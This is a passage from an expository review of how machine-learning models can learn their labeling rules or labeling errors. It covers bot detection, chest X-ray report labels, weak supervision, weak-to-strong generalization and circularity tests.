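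In twibot-2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave an accuracy of 0.82, about five points below the best published model. Verification was part of the labeling rule. Hired workers labeled most of the accounts, but verified accounts were automatically labeled human. The search for accounts also began from well-known verified users, which probably brought in many more verified accounts.

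Another dataset, rtbust-2019, is more like the medical cases. Its makers identified bots by suspicious retweet timing, and the best published model used retweet timing as an input. Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data, and their tree was 22 percentage points less accurate than that model.

If these datasets captured general differences between humans and bots, a model trained on some should work on the others. Hays and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on nine datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each of the ten in turn. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was between 0.52 and 0.57 in six of the ten tests, where chance is 0.5. The best results, between 0.77 and 0.84, were on datasets that shared accounts with the training data or were collected in similar ways.

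Some failure is expected, because a model trained to recognize spammers may not recognize fake followers. But even datasets of the same kind of bot differed. A short decision tree could identify with 97% accuracy which of seven collections a spam bot came from. A more serious limitation is that the random forests used at most four simple counts, such as followers and tweets, because few other features were available in every dataset. Hays and colleagues doubt that more powerful models would do much better, but they did not test this.

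They also could not verify the labels, because Twitter kept its own evidence private. Like earlier researchers, they assumed the labels were correct. They cite evidence that people tend to mistake accounts they disagree with for bots, which suggests that some labels are wrong. The study gives good reason to distrust the published scores, but it can't show how accurate any detector was on Twitter as a whole.

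### Chest X-rays labeled from written reports

The labels in some of the largest public chest X-ray datasets come from a program that processes radiologists' written reports rather than the images. CheXpert contains 224,316 X-rays. Its labeling program applies rules to the radiologist's summary of each examination and marks each of 14 categories as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The same program labeled another 377,110 X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR dataset. Researchers train models to predict these labels from the images, usually counting "not mentioned" as negative.

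The labels often differ from what radiologists see. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each dataset and agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The program may have misread the report, or the report may not describe everything in the image.

Labels from reports and labels from images differ even when radiologists assign both. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) used 500 examinations that one radiologist had labeled from the report and five others had labeled from the image alone. Agreement averaged between 0.31 and 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the differences had a pattern. Reports from intensive care often leave out an enlarged heart unless it has changed significantly. A radiologist who has seen an earlier X-ray may also report that fluid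 around the lungs has "decreased", even though the current X-ray shows too little fluid for another radiologist to mark.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps at a hospital group in Cambridge, England. Of 794 findings that radiologists marked as present in the images, 469 (59%) were negative according to the reports. The images are also an imperfect standard. Radiologists who saw only the images agreed with each other much less than those who read the reports, probably because they lacked the patient's history.

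The program's mistakes in reading reports can also harm an image model. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) describes a rule-based program that was poor at recognizing negation, as in "no pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung). An image model trained on the program's labels detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.934 for a model trained on labels assigned by people. An image model reached 0.939 when its labels came from a neural network that had learned to read the reports, partly from 1,000 hand-labeled examples.

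However, image models do not copy every error in their labels. In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared CheXpert's labels, and image models trained on them, with the judgments of radiologists who had looked at the images. With uncertain labels counted as negative, the labels for an enlarged heart had an F1 of only 0.44, but the image model trained on them had an AUC of 0.82. This AUC shows that the model could rank patients fairly well after training on poor labels. Because F1 and AUC are different measures, the gap between the two scores does not show how much the model improved on its labels.

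The results were much worse for "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. The image model trained with uncertain labels counted as positive had an AUC of 0.30, meaning it usually ranked patients with the condition below patients without it. The images contained the necessary information, since a model trained on better labels reached 0.85. The first model may have failed because report writers name this broad condition mainly when they have not named a more specific one, such as an enlarged heart. The model would then learn to give a low score to images that clearly show an enlarged heart.

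### When the labeler and the model see different things

These cases differ in how much of the labeler's information reaches the model:

| Source of the label | What the label depends on | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Source code, sometimes beyond one function | The code of one function |
| Verified accounts in twibot-2020 | Verified status | Verified status and other account data |
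| Security patch | Which functions the patch changed | The code of one function |
| Chest X-ray report | The radiologist's text | The image |

A model that receives verified status as an input can reproduce that labeling rule exactly, and one that reads a function's code can reproduce much of what an analyzer does. When labels come from a patch or a radiologist's report, the model doesn't see that source, so it can learn only the labeling errors that leave some trace in the code or the image. If a program misreads reports regardless of what the images show, its mistakes act like random label errors and partly cancel out over many examples. The missing labels for enlarged hearts in intensive care are more dangerous because X-rays taken there often show tubes and wires, and a model could learn to lower its estimate of an enlarged heart whenever it sees them.

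This may be why the models that Fytas and colleagues tested agreed better with the image readers than with the report readers on some conditions, even though most of the models had trained on labels from reports. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the models' average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. The model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels.

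### Labels written by language models

Language models now do some of the labeling. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes CleanVul, a dataset whose makers had a language model read code changes and score each from 0 to 4 for how likely it was to fix a vulnerability. They used the scores to remove unrelated changes, such as updates to tests. A detector that sees only one function can't simply repeat the language model's reasoning, because the language model saw the whole change. A language model that labels functions from their code alone is much more like a static analyzer, because the detector sees the same code.

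Zhang and Chen retrained five detectors on labels corrected by the agents that had tested BigVul and the other patch datasets. F1 rose for four of the five detectors on both BigVul and DiverseVul. But the agents had also corrected the test labels, so the detectors may have become better either at finding vulnerabilities or at predicting the agents' decisions.

Manual checks give some support to the first explanation. Two of the study's authors reviewed 581 decisions without knowing the agents' conclusions, and supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the corrections. Agreement with independently produced manual labels was weaker, between 0.36 and 0.55 on the scale used for the X-ray labels. Scoring the retrained detectors against those manual labels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

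A model's score can also be inflated when the model is related to the labeler, for instance because both were built from the same language model. Suppose that each is right about 90% of yes/no cases. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If half of the tested model's errors fall on cases that the labeler also gets wrong, they agree on 90%. The related model would then score eight points higher than an equally accurate unrelated one. The size of this effect in vulnerability datasets is an open question.

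Running the code offers some protection against wrong labels. When an agent confirms a label, it saves an input that triggers the flaw, so anyone can check the label by running that input again. A score from 0 to 4 can't be checked this way, because it depends entirely on how the language model interpreted the code.

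## When can a model be more accurate than its labels?

A model can be more accurate than its labels when its inputs don't reveal which labels are wrong. Training moves its prediction toward the average label among cases with the same inputs, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones if the wrong ones are a minority. If the errors can be predicted from the inputs, the model learns the errors too.

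### Errors that average out

Let a be the share of true positives that have a negative label, and b the share of true negatives that have a positive one. Suppose that both rates are the same whatever the inputs are. Once we know whether a patient is ill, the laboratory values then tell us nothing more about whether the label is wrong. Positive labels come from ill patients with correct labels and healthy patients with wrong ones, so

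P(y = 1 | x) = (1 − a) P(z = 1 | x) + b [1 − P(z = 1 | x)]
= b + (1 − a − b) P(z = 1 | x).

The probability of a positive label is a straight-line function of the probability of illness. If a + b is below 1, the line slopes upward, so both probabilities rank patients in the same order. If a + b equals 1, the labels carry no information about the illness, and if it is above 1, the order reverses.

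The rule in the 1,000-patient example missed 30% of ill patients (a = 0.30) and labelled 8% of healthy ones as ill (b = 0.08). Suppose instead that a clerk makes mistakes at those rates at random, and that the inputs determine who is ill. The best predicted probability of an "ill" label is then 0.70 for every ill patient and 0.08 for every healthy one. A cut-off of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly, even though about 124 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

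If the inputs leave some doubt about who is ill, the cut-off needs adjusting. A patient with a 50% chance of illness has a 0.08 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 39% chance of a positive label. A developer who keeps the cut-off at 0.5 will flag only patients whose chance of illness is above 68%. Finding the right cut-off requires estimates of a and b, which developers usually get by comparing some of the labels with independent reference labels.

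Averaging also requires enough data. A single label for an ill patient is right 70% of the time, while the majority of five labels for ill patients with the same inputs is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 98%. If a fifth of the patients are ill, even a model that identifies them perfectly will have an AUC of only about 0.81 against these labels.

### Errors that a model can learn

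When the error rates depend on the inputs, the formula becomes

P(y = 1 | x) = b(x) + [1 − a(x) − b(x)] P(z = 1 | x).

The extreme case is a labeling rule that uses only features in x. For an ill patient whom the rule misses, a(x) is 1, so the probability of a positive label is zero. That probability is also zero for a healthy patient whom the rule labels correctly. No cut-off can therefore separate these two patients, even if the average error rates are still 0.30 and 0.08.

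Many real labels fall between these extremes. Suppose a quarter of ill patients also have kidney disease, and the labels miss 60% of them but only 20% of the other ill patients. Overall, the labels again miss 30%. A model that receives a measure of kidney function will learn a probability of 0.40 for ill patients with kidney disease, and at a cut-off of 0.5 it will miss all of those patients. A second model, whose inputs determine who is ill but contain no information about the kidneys, will learn a probability of 0.70 for every ill patient and miss none. Whether a model can overcome an error therefore depends on its inputs as well as on the labels.

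Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared learnable and random errors at the same overall accuracy. They trained simple linear classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors, which supplied the labels, used only some of the features. The student, which learned from those labels, used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisors. When the researchers instead made equally accurate labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

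When random errors were added to the labels of one weak classifier, a student trained on those labels still reached about the classifier's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

### Combining several rough rules

Weak supervision means training a model on cheap, imperfect labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists heuristics, distant supervision (labeling text automatically by matching it to an existing database) and the outputs of other models as sources of such labels. Developers often write several rough rules, combine the rules' votes into one label per case, and train a model on those labels.

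Combining rules can remove errors that a single rule would leave in the labels. If three rules are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. If one rule is better than the others, its vote should count for more, and developers can estimate each rule's accuracy without knowing any true answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) traces this idea to Dawid and Skene (1979).

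In a simple version, each rule i is right with the same probability, pᵢ, for positive and negative cases. Let cᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Let mᵢⱼ be twice the share of cases on which rules i and j agree, minus 1. If the rules' errors are independent once the true answer is known, then mᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ. With three rules,

c₁² = m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃.

Suppose that rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁² = 0.64 and rule 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rule 2 and 70% for rule 3. The calculation also assumes that the rules are better than guessing, because rules that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other just as often.

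The method fails when rules share their errors. Suppose all three rules are 80% accurate, but rule 2 is a copy of rule 1. Rules 1 and 2 agree on every case, and each agrees with the independent rule 3 on 68% of cases. The formula then estimates an accuracy of 100% for rules 1 and 2 and 68% for rule 3, so the combined labels will repeat every mistake of rule 1.

The two sepsis rules tested in Mannheim come close to this, because both start from the same orders for antibiotics and cultures. Under this method, their close agreement would count as evidence that both were accurate.

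More unlabeled data would not show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the inputs and each of two supervisors' outputs stay the same, but the true labels differ. In one situation, a student trained on the first supervisor's outputs has a squared error 3 units lower than that supervisor's. In the other, the student's error is 1 unit higher. Telling the two situations apart requires some true labels.

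The final model can also correct errors if it receives inputs that the rules did not use, and it can label cases that no rule covers. Both benefits depend on how the errors relate to the new inputs, as with the chest X-rays labeled from written reports.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

A weak supervisor is a less accurate model or rule whose outputs are used as training labels for a stronger model, the student. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this setup because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used small language models as the supervisors in place of people.

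The researchers trained a small model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels to see how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

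In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a classifier built on features from a newer image model. The student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. With AlexNet's labels, it therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, or 42% of the gap.

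The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Pretraining is when a language model learns from large amounts of text, before developers train it on a particular task. The table shows the results with ordinary training.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students |
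| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% |

Burns and colleagues found that students were more accurate than their supervisors in nearly every setting, but also copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 80% of yes/no questions, a perfect student would agree with it on 80%, so any agreement above that must come from shared errors. The students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy.

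The timing of the errors is further evidence. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the chatbot comparisons. Developers can't do this directly, because finding the peak requires true labels.

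The researchers reduced copying by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In effect, the training target becomes a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, with the student's answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer rose to 75%. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

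The method did not help on every task. It reinforces the answers the student already favors, so it depends on the student being right more often than the supervisor where they disagree. It also needs a good estimate of how common positive cases are. The researchers balanced their datasets and rounded the student's answers so that half of each batch were positive. If a labeling rule flags too many people, an estimate based on its labels would be too high.

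Another experiment comes closest to giving a model the features that define its labels. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's answer. This made the training labels much easier to copy without changing the student's capability. With ordinary training, the average gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the added confidence term, it fell from around 80% to under 5%.

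### How disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must improve on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. They call this disagreement misfit. For predictions of a number, with error measured as the average squared difference,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

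For example, suppose a supervisor predicts how ill patients are, with an average squared error of 5. One unit of this error depends on the patient's age and 4 units depend on the patient's ward, and the two parts are unrelated. The student receives the patient's age but no information related to the ward. It will reproduce the age error and leave out the ward error, so its misfit to the supervisor's labels is 4 and its own error is 5 − 4 = 1.

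The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and measures disagreement by squared distance. Training finds the point closest to the supervisor among those the student can reach. A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the reachable set is convex and contains the truth, the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from supervisor to student and from student to truth.

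The result therefore requires squared error, a convex set of possible students, a truth that the student can represent, and training that finds the exact best fit. The convexity condition holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version for students that can only come close to the truth and that train on a limited number of examples:

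student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − a small term).

Part of the small term is proportional to the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve, so reducing that error by a factor of 100 reduces this part by only a factor of 10.

The theorem is attractive because researchers can measure misfit, the student's disagreement with its supervisor, without true labels. But they need true labels to confirm that the student can represent the true labeling function. A badly trained student will also disagree with its supervisor, and that disagreement is not evidence of improvement. If the student reproduces the supervisor exactly, as it can when its inputs include every feature the rule uses, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

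Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) later relaxed some of the conditions and extended the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. Their guarantee requires swapping the student's and supervisor's predictions in the usual loss, so it does not directly cover the standard method.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the requirements that the set be convex and that it contain the truth. Their inequality holds on average over many random training runs. They also gave a formula for the small term. It is small when the student's predictions are close to the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Such a student has averaged out the mistakes peculiar to one supervisor but keeps any mistake they all share.

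### Too many labels or too much training

More labels always help when the errors are random, but they can eventually do harm when the student can learn the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) showed this for a student and supervisor that are both linear models of the same size. If each model has 1,000 adjustable numbers, the student can copy the supervisor exactly from 1,000 of its labels, and so does not improve on it. With fewer labels, the student loses some of the supervisor's useful signal and some of its error, and it improves only if it loses more of the error.

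The best number of labels depends on the data. In some versions of the model, any number below the limit works if it is a fixed share of the model's size. In others, the number must be above a threshold or in one of two separate ranges. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied students with more features than their supervisors. Extra labels still did harm when there were fewer labels than features, but they helped when there were more.

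Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern with a small neural network. They modified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by putting two digits side by side, both odd or both even, and surrounding each with noise. The network had to classify each pair as odd or even. They also dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, which made them much harder to read. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

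| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor | Student | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

The rise and fall match the theory, but the student's accuracy varied by several points between runs in most rows, so the differences are uncertain.

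This study also explains how a student can learn something its supervisor never learned. The supervisor can label an image correctly if at least one digit is bright. Some of those images also contain a dim digit, so the student gets correct labels for dim digits and can learn to recognize them. It can then classify images with two dim digits, which the supervisor labels poorly. The researchers proved that, with abundant data, a student in their simplified model at some point predicts the true answer even for training examples with wrong labels. In experiments, further training made the student fit the wrong labels too, and its accuracy fell back to about the supervisor's level or lower.

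Early stopping works here because the student learns the true pattern before it learns the exceptions. It is less promising when the labeling rule is the simplest pattern in the data. A sum of ten questionnaire answers is probably easier to learn than anything subtler about autism, so a model whose training stopped early would already have learned most of the rule. When Burns and colleagues deliberately mislabeled the longest questions in a dataset, the student learned this simple error much faster than the mistakes of a real supervisor.

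*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training. Its mathematical bounds depend heavily on the supervisor being reasonably accurate and giving probabilities that match how often it is right.

### Supervisors with different blind spots

Even unlimited labels may not help if the supervisor learned from a different mix of cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data that contain a shortcut, such as photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. A cow in a desert belongs to a minority group, and a model that relies on the background will misclassify it.

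In one analysis of linear models, the minority group's share could differ between the supervisor's training data and the data it labeled for the student. When the shares were equal, the student always improved on its supervisor if it had enough labels. When they differed, the student could fail to improve on its supervisor however many labels it had. This happens, for example, when the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, if the two groups are different enough.

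Experiments on four image datasets gave similar results. Students outperformed a supervisor trained on data with few minority images when their own data had the same imbalance. The improvement shrank as the researchers made the students' data more balanced. The balanced data contained more of the images that the supervisor was likely to label wrongly, although balancing usually reduces a model's reliance on the background.

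The researchers partly fixed this by retraining each student on the cases it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less severely. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The method did not require knowing which images belonged to the minority. The researchers trained only each student's final layer, using fixed features from pretrained image models, so the experiments are close to the setting of the linear theory.

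A student's blind spot can also matter more than a supervisor's overall accuracy when developers choose a supervisor. In the hospital example, the supervisor with a total error of 5 produced a student with an error of 1, because the student could not reproduce the ward error. Another supervisor with no ward error and an age error of 3 would be more accurate, but its student would have an error of 3.

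Li and Cai proved that a student model can be more accurate than the supervisors that label its training data whenever the student is a linear learner of a certain kind. In their example, the supervisors all have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 6 if it can represent the larger part of their mistakes and 3 if it can't. The student can do worse than its supervisors because it can't fully represent the truth either. Li and Cai also showed that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be far from the best choice for the student. A small set of true labels is enough to choose the weights well, provided that it covers the differences that unlabeled data can't resolve.

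### What carries over to large models

Most of these theorems concern linear models or networks with fixed features, whose limits keep them from learning some of the supervisor's errors. A large language model has far fewer such limits. If developers train all its weights on enough examples, it can probably learn almost any pattern of mistakes that is visible in its inputs. Any improvement over the supervisor then has to come from something else, such as a small number of labels, brief training, or knowledge from pretraining that makes the right answer easier to learn than the supervisor's errors.

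Experiments broadly support this account. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, despite having more capacity to copy them. This suggests that pretraining had made the correct concepts easier to learn. The decline in accuracy during training suggests that students copy more errors as training continues. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated the improvement, even when the student was much more capable than the supervisor. The exact thresholds from the linear theory are unlikely to apply to language models, where the quantities they depend on have no clear counterpart.

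A larger student model is not always more accurate. Xu and colleagues trained language models with up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), updating all of them. With a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and the standard loss, a student with 7 billion parameters reached 68.5% accuracy on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, while a student with 14 billion reached 66.0%. Changing the loss to rely less on the supervisor's confidence raised the larger student to 69.2%, level with the smaller one. The choice of loss therefore mattered at least as much here as the student's size.

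Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that their students had probably seen text related to many of the test questions during pretraining, so the labels only had to draw out existing knowledge. The AlexNet experiment is partial evidence against this concern, because the image models had never trained on category labels. The second is that language models learn from human writing, so they may predict human mistakes much better than they predict a small model's mistakes. A student with human supervisors could then find their mistakes easy to copy, as students did when the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the question.

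Labels made by a scoring rule are often just as easy to copy. A strong model trained on the autism questionnaire's labels has a better chance of being more accurate than those labels if it trains on only a few of them, already knows something relevant about autism, and sees a video of the child's behavior instead of the ten answers. Even then, it will learn any of the questionnaire's mistakes that can be predicted from the video.

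## How can one detect that a model has learned the rule?

When a dataset's makers explain how they computed its labels, anyone can check whether the inputs include the measurements they used. But many datasets lack this information, and a company selling a finished model may not disclose its training data. For both situations, researchers at Heidelberg University devised a statistical test called a circularity test. It searches for a small set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly and makes all the others redundant. Hagmann and Riezler presented the test, and Hagmann and colleagues later applied it to the full definition of sepsis.

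### A model with one curve per input

The test relies on generalized additive models, which predict a label by adding up one curve per input:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Each curve can take almost any shape, but an input's contribution never depends on the values of the other inputs. A researcher can therefore plot each curve and see exactly how the model uses that input. If a curve is flat at zero, the input has no effect. For yes/no labels, the model passes the sum of the contributions through an S-shaped function to get a probability.

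The measure of fit, D², compares the model's errors with those of a program that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average label. For numerical labels,

D² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors when always predicting the average).

Suppose four patients have liver scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4. The average is 1, and predicting it for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, or 12 in total. A model that predicts 0, 0, 1 and 3 has a total squared error of 2, so its D² is 1 − 2/12, or 83%. An exact match gives 100%. For yes/no labels, log loss replaces squared error.

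### The two steps

The researchers first choose some candidate inputs, such as those that correlate most strongly with the label. Trying every combination of the 43 inputs in the Mannheim data would require fitting almost nine trillion models, while five candidates require only 31. They then look for the combination with the highest D². If several fit equally well, they take the one with the simplest curves. If the highest D² is far below 1, the test has found no rule.

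For the liver score, the candidates were bilirubin, platelet count, two liver enzymes and a measure of blood clotting. Every model that included bilirubin had a D² of 100%, and the simplest of them used bilirubin alone.

A high D² could also come from an input that predicts the label very well but doesn't determine it, so the second step adds the remaining candidates back and checks their curves. If the inputs found in step one determine the label, the others have nothing left to explain, and their curves go flat. Hagmann and colleagues call this nullification. Without bilirubin, the other four liver measurements reached a D² of 26%, and each had a clear effect. When the researchers added bilirubin, all four curves became flat.

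| Label | Inputs the test identified | D² without them | D² with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine, urine output over 24 hours | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

The shape of the bilirubin curve is even stronger evidence than the fit. The curve is flat except for jumps at the thresholds in the SOFA table, such as 1.2 and 5.9 mg/dl. A natural relationship between bilirubin and liver failure would be unlikely to jump at exactly those values.

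### Testing a closed model

The same test works on a model whose training data and parameters are secret, as long as the researcher can give it inputs and read its answers. The researcher fits the additive model to those answers instead of the labels. If the defining features alone reproduce the answers and the curves for all other features become flat, the model has very probably learned the rule.

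Hagmann and colleagues applied this test to the liver network that rated nearly everyone healthy when they blanked its bilirubin readings. Bilirubin alone reproduced the network's outputs with a D² of 99%, compared with 40% for an additive model without bilirubin. For a network trained without bilirubin, adding bilirubin to the additive model raised D² only from 34% to 39% and did not change the shapes of the other curves.

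The patent-search experiment includes the same kind of control, a network trained without citations. Hagmann and Riezler first fitted additive models to 106,690 answers from the network that had citations among its inputs. When the additive model also included the citations, D² was 100% and the curves for text similarity were flat. When they fitted an additive model with citations to the control network's answers, the text curves were not flat, so the test does not find a copied rule in every model.

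Blanking the citations, a cruder check, cut the first network's F1 from 100% to 0%. This check shows that a network depends on an input, but not whether it could have worked without that input. Only the second network's F1 of 75.9% is evidence on that point.

An auditor can fail to detect that a model has learned the rule if the defining features are missing from the auditor's data. In the patent results, an additive model that used only text similarity still reproduced the first network's answers with a D² of 69%. An auditor who didn't know about the citations might conclude that the network mostly compares texts, but its answers correlate with text similarity only because patents that cite each other tend to be similar.

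Between these extremes, the curves show partial copying. When a network had only inventor citations, both text curves stayed steep. When it also had examiner citations, one text curve went flat and the other became less steep.

### What the test can get wrong

A true cause that fully determines the outcome would also pass both steps. Suppose a technician looks at 1,000 samples of water and notes which have frozen, and the inputs include each sample's temperature. Temperature will fit the notes almost perfectly and flatten every other curve, although the technician never applied a rule. This happens because nullification mathematically requires only that some inputs determine the label, whether or not they do so through a rule. This is a small concern in medicine, because diseases rarely follow one measurement so exactly, but a positive result is still a reason to check how the labels were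 made.

Rules that are not sums cause the opposite error. The kidney score is the larger of its creatinine and urine scores, so a patient who gets 3 points on each has a kidney score of 3, but adding the two would give 6. That is why D² stopped at 95%. It got that high partly because patients with very high creatinine usually also produced little urine, so the urine curve could reproduce most of the rule by itself. The creatinine curve matched the rule less well because few patients had high creatinine and normal urine output.

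A worse case is a rule that marks patients who have exactly one of two signs. If each sign occurs independently in half the patients, neither correlates with the label, and an additive model using both has a D² of zero. The researchers would probably drop both signs when choosing candidates. Hagmann and Riezler's general formula allows a joint surface for two inputs, which could represent this rule, but 43 inputs form 903 pairs. Hagmann and colleagues reply that most consensus definitions they know of combine sums, maximums and "and" conditions. This makes the problem less worrying in medicine than for labels from a program that analyzes computer code.

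The test can also miss part of a rule if that part rarely changes the label in the data. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2, but the test identified only the infection, and the curve for SOFA was flat. Infection alone gave the right label for 98.1% of the 28,122 records with an infection, because only 522 of them had a SOFA score below 2. The test correctly described what a model could learn from these patients, but it did not recover the rule. On an ordinary ward, more infected patients have healthy organs, and a model that had learned only "infection means sepsis" would wrongly label them all septic.

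The test also has no fixed cut-off for a D² "close to 1". The researchers counted a score of 95% as a detection for the kidneys partly because they already knew the rule. With only a few hundred measurement points, flexible curves could reach 95% by memorizing individual patients. The researchers had more than 300,000 points, so this was not a danger for them.

### Very simple models

A quicker check is to test a very simple model, like the one-question tree that separated humans from bots by the word "earthquake". If such a model scores almost perfectly, the label may be easier to predict than the phenomenon. The score doesn't show whether the cause is a labeling rule, an accident of data collection or a truly simple phenomenon. A poor score doesn't rule out a labeling rule, because many rules are too complicated for a simple model. For example, a one-question tree could not compute a SOFA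 total from six organ systems.

For text, researchers can withhold the part the model is supposed to judge. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 42 tasks in which a model predicts which texts people preferred. In one task, the model had to separate accepted, well-rated answers on a mathematics forum from poorly rated ones. A simple word-based model that read only the answers had an AUC of 0.658. A similar model that read only the questions had an AUC of 0.650, so most of the apparent skill at judging answers did not require reading them.

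The researchers then rebalanced the data so that the question's wording and the year no longer predicted the label. The question-only AUC fell to 0.469, about chance, while the answer-only AUC fell only to 0.621. They warn that a stronger model might still extract some information about the label from the questions.

The detection methods were also tested on planted false clues. In one test, a footnote mark was added to 55% of the preferred jokes and 15% of the others, so the mark alone would give an AUC of 0.70. The methods detected this clue and the other planted ones. Such testing is good practice, but it only shows that the methods find the kinds of clue somebody thought to plant.

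### Deleting the defining features

In their tutorial slides *Validity*, Riezler and Hagmann recommend detecting circular features and removing them from datasets and models. The steam-trap study, *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, shows why removing columns may not remove the rule. Its labels came from rules about temperature, sound and how often the valve opened and closed. The researchers started with 117 inputs and deleted the label fields, earlier predictions and the most obvious products of the rules. With the remaining 108, their best model agreed with 98.5% of the test labels.

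That model still received temperature, sound and cycling measurements, from which it could have reconstructed the rules. For example, if a rule uses the difference between the temperatures on either side of the valve, deleting the difference column achieves little while both temperatures remain, because a model built from decision trees can approximate the subtraction with a series of cut-offs.

The researchers then deleted 27 more inputs, including temperature differences, ratios and measures of cycling, and F1 dropped sharply. As explained earlier, this drop has two possible causes. Deleting the groups one at a time would have shown which of them mattered, but not why. The study also had no baseline that applied the original rules directly. The researchers acknowledge that only independent fault labels can settle the question, and they point to an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in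 which diagnostic engineers helped label the traps and took some suspect ones apart.

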